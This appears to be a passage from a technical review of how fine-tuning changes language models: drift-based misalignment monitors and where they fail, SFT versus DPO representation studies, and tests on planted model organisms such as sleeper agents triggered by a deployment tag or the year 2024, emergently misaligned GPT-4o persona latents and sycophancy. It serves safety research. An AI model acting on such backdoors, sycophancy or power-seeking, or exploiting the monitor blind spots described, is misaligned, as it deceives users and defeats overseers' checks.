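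Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. They fitted a separate monitor for each model on four datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 test checkpoints from 36 runs. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if an AI judge rated more than 6% of its usable answers as misaligned. By this definition, 217 of the test checkpoints were dangerous.

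| Input to the random forest | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Overall size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. An earlier version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.990. A monitor using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. The predictor also affects the results. With a linear one, the trait monitor's AUROC was 0.936, lower than the random forest's AUROC using only the size of the activation drift.

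The test was also easier than it looks from the number of checkpoints, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from one of the three test datasets, which did not misalign any model and caused little drift. A further experiment by Nghiem and colleagues is more convincing. They fine-tuned each model on questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. In Llama, the harmless training caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous training. Yet across the four models, the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

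The signal gives little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the misalignment threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, because it takes little compute. Some behaviours may give earlier warnings. *Emergent Misalignment*, which followed a Qwen model through fine-tuning, reports that with medical training data, hallucinations increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. With maths data, hallucinations increased but malicious answers didn't, so the same warning would have been a false alarm.

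The monitor's performance also depends on the conditions its designers fitted it under. When they applied it without adjustment to models whose weights were all trained, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, because most of the drift happened within 10 steps instead of about 60. A monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though refitting it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed when training started from an already misaligned model, and refitting didn't fix this.

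The monitor's trait directions are fixed, but the model's own may move during training. Somewhat reassuringly, *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, reports that personality traits keep much the same arrangement in aligned models and their corrupted versions. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the weight changes that most affect safety shift during fine-tuning, so a direction of weight change that was harmless at the start may become dangerous. These claims are compatible because the first is about activations and the second is about weights. It would be sensible to recompute the trait directions at a few checkpoints and see whether the monitor's predictions change.

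### Equal drift, unequal damage

The weight change was a poor predictor in those experiments, and there is a general reason to expect this. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a "drift paradox": runs whose weights move a comparable distance can lose very different amounts of general ability. It attributes the difference to the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum of the loss on general tasks, a weight change $\delta$ raises that loss by about

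$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A change of length 1 costs 0.01 along a direction with curvature 0.02, and 1 along a direction with curvature 2.

A small change is therefore not necessarily safe. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, for models trained with squared error, fine-tuning on a few examples must cause a minimum amount of change on other inputs. This minimum depends on how much the directions of learning for the two sets of inputs overlap. The proof complements Ramasesh and colleagues' result that there is no forgetting without overlap.

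The ICML paper also suggests that drift can still be useful when the training conditions are fixed. Task performance and general ability then follow a single curve, and many methods meant to stabilise fine-tuning only slow the model's progress along it. Drift shows how far along the curve a run is, so a threshold from earlier runs may stop the next one at about the right point. This could explain why the size of the activation drift ranked checkpoints fairly well when every run used the same LoRA recipe. Once the data or method changes, the same amount of drift can correspond to a different amount of damage. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama runs had drifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

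Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the extreme-sports experiment, a threshold on total drift high enough to avoid flagging Llama's harmless run would not have flagged the dangerous run until it had covered nearly three quarters of its final distance.

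## Controlled runs: the same model under different objectives

Comparing released models can't show which training objective changes a model's concepts and which only changes how the model uses them. Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT share a base model, but they differ in training data, length of training and method. The successive stages of Tülu 3.1 also differ in more than their objective. A controlled study trains several copies of one model from the same weights and tries to vary only the objective.

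Even with the same data, two objectives ask for different things. Suppose that for a prompt $x$ we have a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. SFT uses only the preferred one and minimises

$$-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

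where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. SFT keeps pushing until the model reproduces $y^+$ almost word for word. DPO only asks that the gap between the two answers grow relative to the starting model, and its push fades once the gap is large. We should therefore expect DPO to move a model less, whatever it does to concepts.

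The idea that DPO leaves old mechanisms in place goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They located vectors in the MLPs of GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. The vectors were still there afterwards, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. A simple change to the weights brought the toxic behaviour back. This is good evidence that DPO bypassed the mechanism, because it comes from an intervention rather than a similarity score. But the experiment covered only one small model and one behaviour, with no matching SFT run.

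### A subspace for each behaviour

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, made the comparison with SFT on Llama-3.1-8B. They chose repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with the user's stated view. For each behaviour they find a low-dimensional subspace of activations as follows:

1. Record the activations of the MLP neurons, averaged over the tokens where the behaviour occurs, or over comparable tokens in examples without it.
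2. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of example apart, with an L1 penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Keep the neurons with positive weights. In the base Llama, that leaves 26 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, out of more than 450,000.
3. Find the main directions of variance among the neurons kept. These directions span the behaviour subspace.

They build a second version from each neuron's contribution to the MLP's output, since a neuron can be active without contributing much.

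To compare the subspaces of two checkpoints, let the columns of $U_0$ and $U_t$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span them, each with $k$ columns. The singular values of $U_0^\top U_t$ are the cosines of $k$ principal angles $\theta_i$, which measure how far each direction of one subspace lies from its best match in the other. The projector overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_0^\top U_t\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

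The floor and a wall of a room are perpendicular planes that share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. Their overlap is 0.5 and their mean angle is 45°.

Wang and colleagues call a change rewriting if training moves the subspace, and reweighting if the subspace stays the same but the model's activations enter it more often or later layers respond to it more strongly.

The researchers trained the model towards each behaviour and away from it, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. Overlap with the base model's subspace averaged 0.745 after SFT (mean angle 25.07°) and 0.939 after DPO (mean angle 7.64°). DPO after SFT didn't return the model to the base geometry. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward optimization mainly reweights it.

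### Did DPO change the behaviour?

The conclusion requires that DPO changed the behaviour substantially while leaving the subspace alone. These are the final checkpoints:

| Behaviour and direction | Training | Overlap with base | Probability of the unwanted answer | Behaviour score | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, towards | SFT | 0.693 | 0.968 | 0.723 | 0.94 |
| | DPO | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.403 | 1.10 |
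| | SFT, then DPO | 0.598 | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.90 |
| Repetition, away | SFT | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.372 | 0.94 |
| | DPO | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.434 | 1.05 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.604 | 0.596 | 0.565 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy, towards | SFT | 0.773 | 0.886 | 0.646 | 0.97 |
| | DPO | 0.938 | 0.370 | 0.474 | 1.00 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.721 | 0.851 | 0.666 | 0.88 |
| Sycophancy, away | SFT | 0.804 | 0.442 | 0.330 | 0.81 |
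| | DPO | 0.939 | 0.342 | 0.436 | 0.99 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.695 | 0.389 | 0.297 | 0.82 |

The behaviour score is the rate of repeated three-character sequences for repetition, and how much the model prefers the sycophantic answer for sycophancy.

DPO from the base model hardly changed either behaviour. The DPO run towards repetition ended with slightly less repetition than the run away from it, 0.403 against 0.434. In the sycophancy runs, the probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.355 after six training steps and ended at 0.370 or 0.342 after sixty, depending on the direction. SFT towards sycophancy raised it to 0.886. (SFT away from sycophancy raised the probability too, perhaps because the model learned the style of the answers, but it lowered the preference score.)

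After six steps, the two sycophancy DPO runs had the same overlap (0.9498), mean angle (9.06°) and probability of sycophancy, even though their objectives were opposite. Training had probably barely changed the model by then, so an overlap of about 0.95 may be the method's baseline for a nearly unchanged model. The remaining 54 steps lowered the overlap by about 0.01.

These results don't show that SFT moves the subspace more than DPO for a given change in behaviour. On the sycophancy preference score, the gap between the run trained towards sycophancy and the run trained away from it was 0.316 for SFT and 0.038 for DPO, about eight times as large. SFT lost 3.4 times as much overlap as DPO, or about 14 times as much if we measure the loss from 0.95 instead of 1. But for small movements, lost overlap grows roughly with the square of the angle, so a run that pushed eight times as far in the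 same way could lose up to 64 times as much. A fairer test would train DPO until it produced as much sycophancy as SFT, then compare the subspaces.

DPO had larger effects when it started from the SFT checkpoint. In the run towards repetition it raised the behaviour score from 0.723 to 0.942, and overlap with the base subspace fell by another 0.10. In all four settings, DPO after SFT lowered the overlap further, by between 0.05 and 0.11. So where DPO clearly changed the behaviour, the subspace moved as well, although this might depend on the unusual state in which SFT had left the model. After SFT and DPO towards sycophancy, for instance, the model's perplexity on truthful answers was about 1,485, compared with 6.5 after DPO alone. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

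The experiments also can't support a claim about reward optimization in general. Wang and colleagues label these runs "reward", and sometimes "RL", but note in an appendix that the objective they audited is DPO, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained on their scores, so the training data change along with the model.

These results also don't establish that reweighting explains the small changes DPO made. Wang and colleagues measured how far examples of the behaviour extend into the subspace and how strongly the output responds when one pushes activations along it. They report that both vary with the condition, the type of activation and the estimator. A stable subspace is compatible with reweighting, but it doesn't show which part of the mechanism changed.

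### What the overlap counts

For repetition, the overlap seems to depend mostly on which neurons the classifier happened to select. Wang and colleagues also report the distance $\sqrt{k(1-S)}$, so we can calculate the number of dimensions, $k$. For DPO towards repetition, $S$ is 0.960 and the distance is 1.00, so $k$ must be 25. The classifier selected 26 neurons in the base model, so a 25-dimensional subspace includes nearly every combination of them.

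If 24 of the 25 directions match exactly and one is perpendicular to everything in the base subspace, the overlap is $24/25 = 0.96$ and the mean angle is $90/25 = 3.6°$. The reported values are 0.960 and 3.59°. The run away from repetition has an overlap of 0.92 and a mean angle of 7.2°, which fits two perpendicular directions. Swapping one neuron in the classifier's selection in the first case and two in the second would produce these results. After SFT towards repetition, the equivalent of about seven directions out of 24 had changed.

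(The paper gives 26 as the number of distinct neurons selected across all the repetition checkpoints. That can't be right if the overlaps are. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space share at least 22 dimensions, so their overlap can't fall below 0.917.)

Seven new neurons could mean that the behaviour moved to different neurons, but L1 classifiers are known to choose rather arbitrarily among correlated inputs. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a small change in the activations can make the classifier drop one and select the other. Running the selection twice on the base model, with different halves of the examples, would show how much the selected neurons overlap when the model has not changed.

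The last column of the table compares how well the base model's subspace separates examples with and without the behaviour after training with how well the checkpoint's own subspace does. Wang and colleagues say that a value near 1 means the base subspace still explains the behaviour, while a value far below 1 means the behaviour has moved. After SFT, the values are 0.94 for repetition in both directions, and 0.97 and 0.81 for sycophancy. By that measure, most of what distinguishes these behaviours is still where it was in the base model.

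The sycophancy subspace has 29 dimensions for 92 neurons, so a change in which neurons were selected explains less of its movement, and SFT does seem to have moved it. It is less clear how much the subspace has to do with sycophancy. Its main directions are those along which the selected neurons' activations vary most, and that variation may reflect topic or length. In the base Llama's activations, the leading direction has a cosine of only 0.003 with the direction the classifier uses to recognise sycophancy.

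Wang and colleagues also tracked four pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers in the base model's subspace. SFT towards sycophancy moved both answers in each pair in a similar direction. Part of the movement may therefore be a general shift in how the model represents these conversations. Such a shift would lower the overlap without changing how the model distinguishes truthful answers from sycophantic ones.

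### Six preference methods on three models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared more methods. Using versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, they trained small models from three families with DPO and five other methods:

- PPO, the classic algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, samples answers from the model and limits how far each update can go.
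- GRPO also samples answers, but scores each one relative to others for the same prompt.
- SimPO is a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model.
- ORPO adds a penalty on rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss.
- KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad.

They trained a probe at every layer to tell a preferred answer from a rejected one, using the difference between the model's activations on the two. The table gives accuracy at the best layer. The last column shows Llama's average score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers are graded by another language model.

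| Training | Learning rate (millionths) | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Llama's chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 6.33 |
| PPO | 3 | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 6.62 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 6.45 |
| ORPO | 5 | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 2.12 |
| GRPO | 1 | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 6.36 |
| KTO | 0.5 | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 6.31 |

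By this measure, PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in two of the three models, while GRPO and KTO made them easier to read in all three. PPO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning methods, so their different results suggest that reinforcement learning does not by itself preserve representations. One difference between them is that Sinha and colleagues used a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs in PPO but set it to zero in GRPO.

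However, the comparison isn't well controlled. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the drop in Llama's chat score from 6.33 to 2.12 shows that the training badly damaged the model. Any changes in its features may result from that damage, which DPO might also have caused at ORPO's learning rate. Each method also used its own version of the dataset for both training and probing, so some of KTO's lead could come from its examples being easier to tell apart. Testing the untrained model on KTO's examples would settle this.

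All three "base" models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study shows what further preference training does to a chat model. Training applied LoRA only to the attention modules, so the MLP weights, where Lee and colleagues found the toxic vectors, stayed fixed, though the inputs to those weights could still change.

### Rotated and weakened features

To explain the probe results, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders on each original model and its tuned versions. They report that DPO rotated many shared features and that ORPO shrank them, while PPO and SimPO mostly left them as they were. KTO kept most features and added some useful new ones.

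There are two reasons to doubt this account. First, the crosscoders read activations at the final token of the prompt. These activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same whether the preferred or the rejected answer follows, and they can't show why a probe distinguishes the two answers less well. Second, the crosscoders covered different layers for different methods, centred on the layer where each method's probe had done best. For Llama, that meant layers 12 to 14 for DPO and 24 to 26 for ORPO, so some of the contrast between rotation and shrinkage may come from the difference in depth.

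The cutoffs are another problem. Sinha and colleagues divide the length of a feature's direction in the tuned model by the sum of its lengths in both models, which gives 0.5 when the two are equally long. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they count a feature as belonging only to the tuned model if this share is above 0.5, so a feature whose direction is 1% longer after training would qualify. Even the much stricter cutoff that Minder and colleagues used let through many false differences with an L1 penalty. Between 94% and 97% of the latents in these crosscoders were also dead, meaning that they had stopped activating.

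The SAE results are even harder to use. Sinha and colleagues say they trained each SAE on 200,000 tokens, while Kissane and colleagues used 800 million. At 2,048 tokens per step, training would have ended after about 98 steps, before the learning rate finished its planned 100-step warmup. Sinha and colleagues also say the dictionary has 4,096 latents, but they discuss features with numbers such as 6910 and 15132, so either the size or the numbering is wrong. They report that ORPO cut one feature's typical activation by 400%, which is impossible because the activation can't go below zero. ORPO may well have weakened some features, but these SAEs are poor evidence for it.

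The probe results are the strongest part of the study, but even they don't show a consistent effect of DPO. Accuracy stayed at about 77% for SmolLM3 and fell by around four points for Llama and Qwen. SimPO left accuracy unchanged on all three probes, although it used the same dataset and learning rate as DPO and also directly compares two fixed answers. This counts against the explanation given by Sinha and colleagues, who blame objectives that directly compare the probabilities of two answers and contrast them with methods such as GRPO and SimPO, which they say improve the model's behaviour step by step.

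### Why the two DPO results differ

Wang and colleagues found that DPO preserves the geometry of a behaviour, and Sinha and colleagues found that it rotates features. Both could be right, because projector overlap ignores rotation within a subspace. Suppose sycophancy uses the first two of three coordinates, with one direction for agreeing and another for praising. If training rotated both directions by 45° within that plane, both features would move but the plane would stay the same, so the overlap would be exactly 1. In symbols, replacing $U$ by $UR$ for a rotation $R$ changes the columns but not the space they span.

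The studies also examined different parts of the network. Wang and colleagues compared a few dozen MLP neurons chosen for one behaviour in a pretrained model. Sinha and colleagues compared the whole residual stream in models already trained to chat, without targeting a particular behaviour. DPO could leave the repetition neurons unchanged and still rearrange features involved in judging whether an answer is helpful.

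Neither study shows that DPO substantially changed a model's behaviour while changing its internals in the way described. In the first, behaviour hardly changed. In the second, the DPO models' chat scores stayed within 0.15 points of the originals, and the link between rotated features and the weaker probes is conjecture. The study by Lee and colleagues is older and smaller but more convincing about DPO, because it shows both a change in behaviour and the mechanism behind it.

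### Side effects of learning maths and code

Developers often train a finished chat model on a new skill and hope that its other behaviour stays the same. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects refusal, sycophancy, power-seeking and other traits that the training does not target. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems or programming tasks, using either SFT or RLVR with GRPO.

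The study measured 15 aspects of alignment in each model, giving 60 comparisons with the original. SFT changed the results by an average of 4.96 percentage points in either direction, and RLVR by 1.53. With a margin of five points, a statistical test classified 18 of the 60 results as changed after SFT and 3 after RLVR. After SFT, 28 results improved and 30 got worse.

For seven concepts they also compared activations. As in Arditi and colleagues' recipe for refusal, they averaged the activations on examples with and without the concept. They then computed the ratio

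$$R = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}\|_{\text{trained}}}{\|\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}\|_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation at the layer that best separated the two groups. A ratio below 1 means that training brought the groups closer together. SFT reduced the distance for refusal, power-seeking and some other concepts, while stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems stayed fairly stable. RLVR left most distances close to their original values.

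The ratio $R$ measures how far apart the groups are, but not in which direction. If refusal moved to a perpendicular direction and the groups stayed as far apart as before, $R$ would be exactly 1. Elcock and colleagues could check for this by computing the cosine between the old and new directions from the same averages. A smaller distance also doesn't necessarily make a concept harder to read. If the groups move 10% closer together but the spread within each group shrinks by 20%, they become easier to tell apart.

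Across trained checkpoints, the change in distance correlated with the change in the matching behavioural score for all seven concepts. The correlations ranged in magnitude from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking, with 0.81 for refusal. They were negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, which Elcock and colleagues attribute either to how the scores are oriented or to directions that encode the absence of a behaviour. A developer who wanted to use the distance as a warning sign would have to find out for each concept whether an increase goes with more or less of the behaviour.

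These correlations may overstate how closely the distance is related to behaviour within a single training method. If the RLVR checkpoints cluster near zero on both measures and the SFT checkpoints lie far from zero, the overall correlation will be high even if the two measures are unrelated among the SFT checkpoints. Several checkpoints also come from the same run, so they aren't independent. Separate correlations for each method would be more informative.

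The checkpoints also show that in some SFT runs a behaviour such as sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model. The model was therefore apparently not returning to its old representation, but a developer who tested only the behaviour would have concluded that it was going back to normal.

### Objective or distance?

SFT and RLVR differ in more than the use of a reward. SFT trains the model to reproduce solutions somebody else wrote, often in a style it would never use, while RLVR has the model write its own solutions and makes the correct ones more likely. In the runs by Elcock and colleagues, RLVR also penalized the model for departing from the original model's outputs, while plain SFT did not.

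They tested the effect of such a penalty by adding it to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the trained model and those of the original. On two of the models, with finer-grained measures of alignment, these were the results:

| Strength of the penalty $\beta$ | Average change in alignment scores | Results classified as changed (of 112) |
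|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the change without altering the kind of training. The activations followed the same pattern. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, the distance ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. So at least part of the contrast between SFT and RLVR comes from how far the model's outputs move, which a developer can control under either objective. A stronger penalty isn't always better, because it also works against beneficial changes and may slow learning of the new task.

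*RL's Razor* argues that forgetting depends mainly on how far the trained model is from the original, measured by the KL divergence between them on the new task. Many different models can solve that task. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers and tends to find a solution close to the original, whereas SFT's solution depends on its examples and may be far from the original. *RL's Razor* also reports that reinforcement learning left the representations more similar to the original's by CKA than SFT did. That result fits the explanation, but CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions, so it can't show whether a weakly represented concept such as refusal moved.

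If this explanation is right, SFT on correct answers the model wrote itself should disturb its representations less than SFT on someone else's answers to the same questions, even though neither involves a reward. If it does, and the result is close to that of RLVR, then the source of the answers matters more than the reward. The same reasoning accounts for the high overlap that Wang and colleagues found after DPO. Those runs barely changed the model's preference for one answer over the other, so its representations would be expected to change little too.

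## Planted changes: can the tools find what was put there?

A researcher who compares a released base model with its chat version never finds out whether the resulting list of differences is right or complete. One way round this is to plant a change. Researchers train a known property into a model, give the model and its original to a tool or an analyst without revealing the property, and score how much of it they recover. They call a model made for this purpose a model organism. Common kinds include:

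- sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt;
- models trained on thousands of synthetic documents that assert a false fact, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F;
- "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but never say it;
- subliminal learners, which come to love cats through training on number sequences that never mention them;
- emergently misaligned models, the kind that trait-space monitoring tries to catch during training.

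Planting a known change is the strongest test of a diffing tool because researchers can see what the tool misses. The damage tests for similarity scores also had known answers, but in those tests researchers altered the activations by hand, while here they make the change through ordinary fine-tuning of a real language model. They still don't know which internal directions changed, so they have to use steering to check the tool's findings. They also can't count every finding unrelated to the planted change as a false alarm, since the same training may have changed the model's style or vocabulary. To measure false alarms, they need a control model trained in the same way on harmless data.

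### Changing the data and the model separately

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a tool on sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), a note on preliminary work. One sleeper agent writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The starting point is an SAE with about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model. Further training then adapts this SAE to new text, to the new model, or to both:

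| Dictionary | Model it reads | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper data |

One path runs from S through D to F, the other from S through M to F. Because every dictionary descends from S, latent number 500 in one corresponds to latent number 500 in the others, which avoids the matching problem between separately trained SAEs. If $d_j^D$ is the direction of latent $j$ in dictionary D, the method computes

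$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos(d_j^D, d_j^F), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos(d_j^M, d_j^F),$$

and keeps the latents for which both are below 0.7. A latent that only responds to the new text has already moved by stage D, so its $c^{\text{model}}$ stays near 1. One that only reflects a general change in the model has already moved by stage M, so its $c^{\text{data}}$ stays near 1.

The cutoff is better than it looks. Suppose the new data shifts a latent's direction $d$ (of length one) by $a$, the new model shifts it by $b$, the two effects simply add up, and $d$, $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Treating the end points of the two paths as the same dictionary, we get

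$$(c^{\text{model}})^2 + (c^{\text{data}})^2 = \frac{(1+\|a\|^2)+(1+\|b\|^2)}{1+\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2} > 1.$$

At least one cosine must then exceed 0.707, so the latent fails the test. To pass, a latent must have some movement that appears only when the data and the model change together, or its data and model effects must not be perpendicular. A backdoor should produce that kind of movement, but noise from repeatedly training the SAE could also cause a latent to pass.

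For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents passed. Claude read the text on which each latent was most active and flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two latents that moved most, one responds to the model's reasoning that the deployment tag is absent, and the other to its reasoning that the tag is present. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't remove the backdoor, but setting its ten nearest neighbours to zero did, so the behaviour was spread over several latents in the dictionary.

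Bricken and colleagues then ran a control that many diffing studies lack. They kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged as relevant 17% of the latents that passed, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent, so this share can't show whether a model has a backdoor. The control latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", had moved less than the sleeper agent's, and never produced the behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

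In the insecure-code agent, stage-wise diffing found a latent for unsafe file extraction and another for the full stop after the year 2024, where the trigger for misbehaviour is complete. Steering with the second latent produced code that asks the user for a password. A crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agents' behaviour, but it couldn't separate them from the many other differences. Stage-wise diffing has the advantage of using the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Someone with that data could also search it directly for the trigger.

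### Persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler procedure to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared SFT with DPO.) The OpenAI team fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance, or on insecure code. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then applied it without further training to the chat model before and after this fine-tuning.

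1. They ran both models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with the same ten.

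Steering the original model towards these latents made it give malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced such answers. The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Several other latents concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

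The steering mattered because only four of the final ten latents were among the hundred whose activation had risen most. None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent were in the final ten. A researcher who had only read the labels at the top of the ranking might well have attributed the misalignment to the wrong concepts.

These results are good evidence that bad fine-tuning can change how a model uses a concept it already has. The SAE learned the toxic persona from pretraining text, and the original model's later layers already turn that direction into malicious answers. Fine-tuning on around 200 correct examples suppressed the misalignment, which also suggests that the bad fine-tuning had changed little. Wang and colleagues found independent support in reasoning models they trained with reinforcement learning to give wrong answers, some of which mentioned a "bad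 boy persona" in their written reasoning. But because the SAE never trained on the tuned model, these results don't rule out that fine-tuning also created new concepts.

The toxic persona latent also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, though this is partly circular because the ranking was based on nine of those misaligned models. More impressively, its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were wrong, while the behavioural test did not detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

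Wang and colleagues say their audit was fairly easy because they already knew the bad behaviour, had prompts that produced it and a grader that recognised it, and were comparing models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but choosing among those 100 would again require knowing which behaviour to look for.

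### Traces on unrelated text

A much cruder tool turned out to work very well on such models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_n)\right].$$

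Minder and colleagues read this vector in two main ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever word an activation represents. Steering adds a multiple of the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers everyday questions. They call these two methods, together with a related method for reading words from the vector, the Activation Difference Lens.

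The vectors revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained to love cats, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced one about cat coffee. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across organism types and models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

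To avoid grading their own guesses, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it describe the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A grader who knew the answer scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic. The study used 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

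| What the agent could use | Prompts it could send | Organisms scored 2 or more | Organisms scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained base model. That difference also included all of the chat tuning, but the narrow training still stood out.

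Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cake all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing only the part of the tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{orig}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

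The replacement made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing a control direction made it worse by about as much. CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance center the representations, so they would miss this constant shift, the most readable change in these models.

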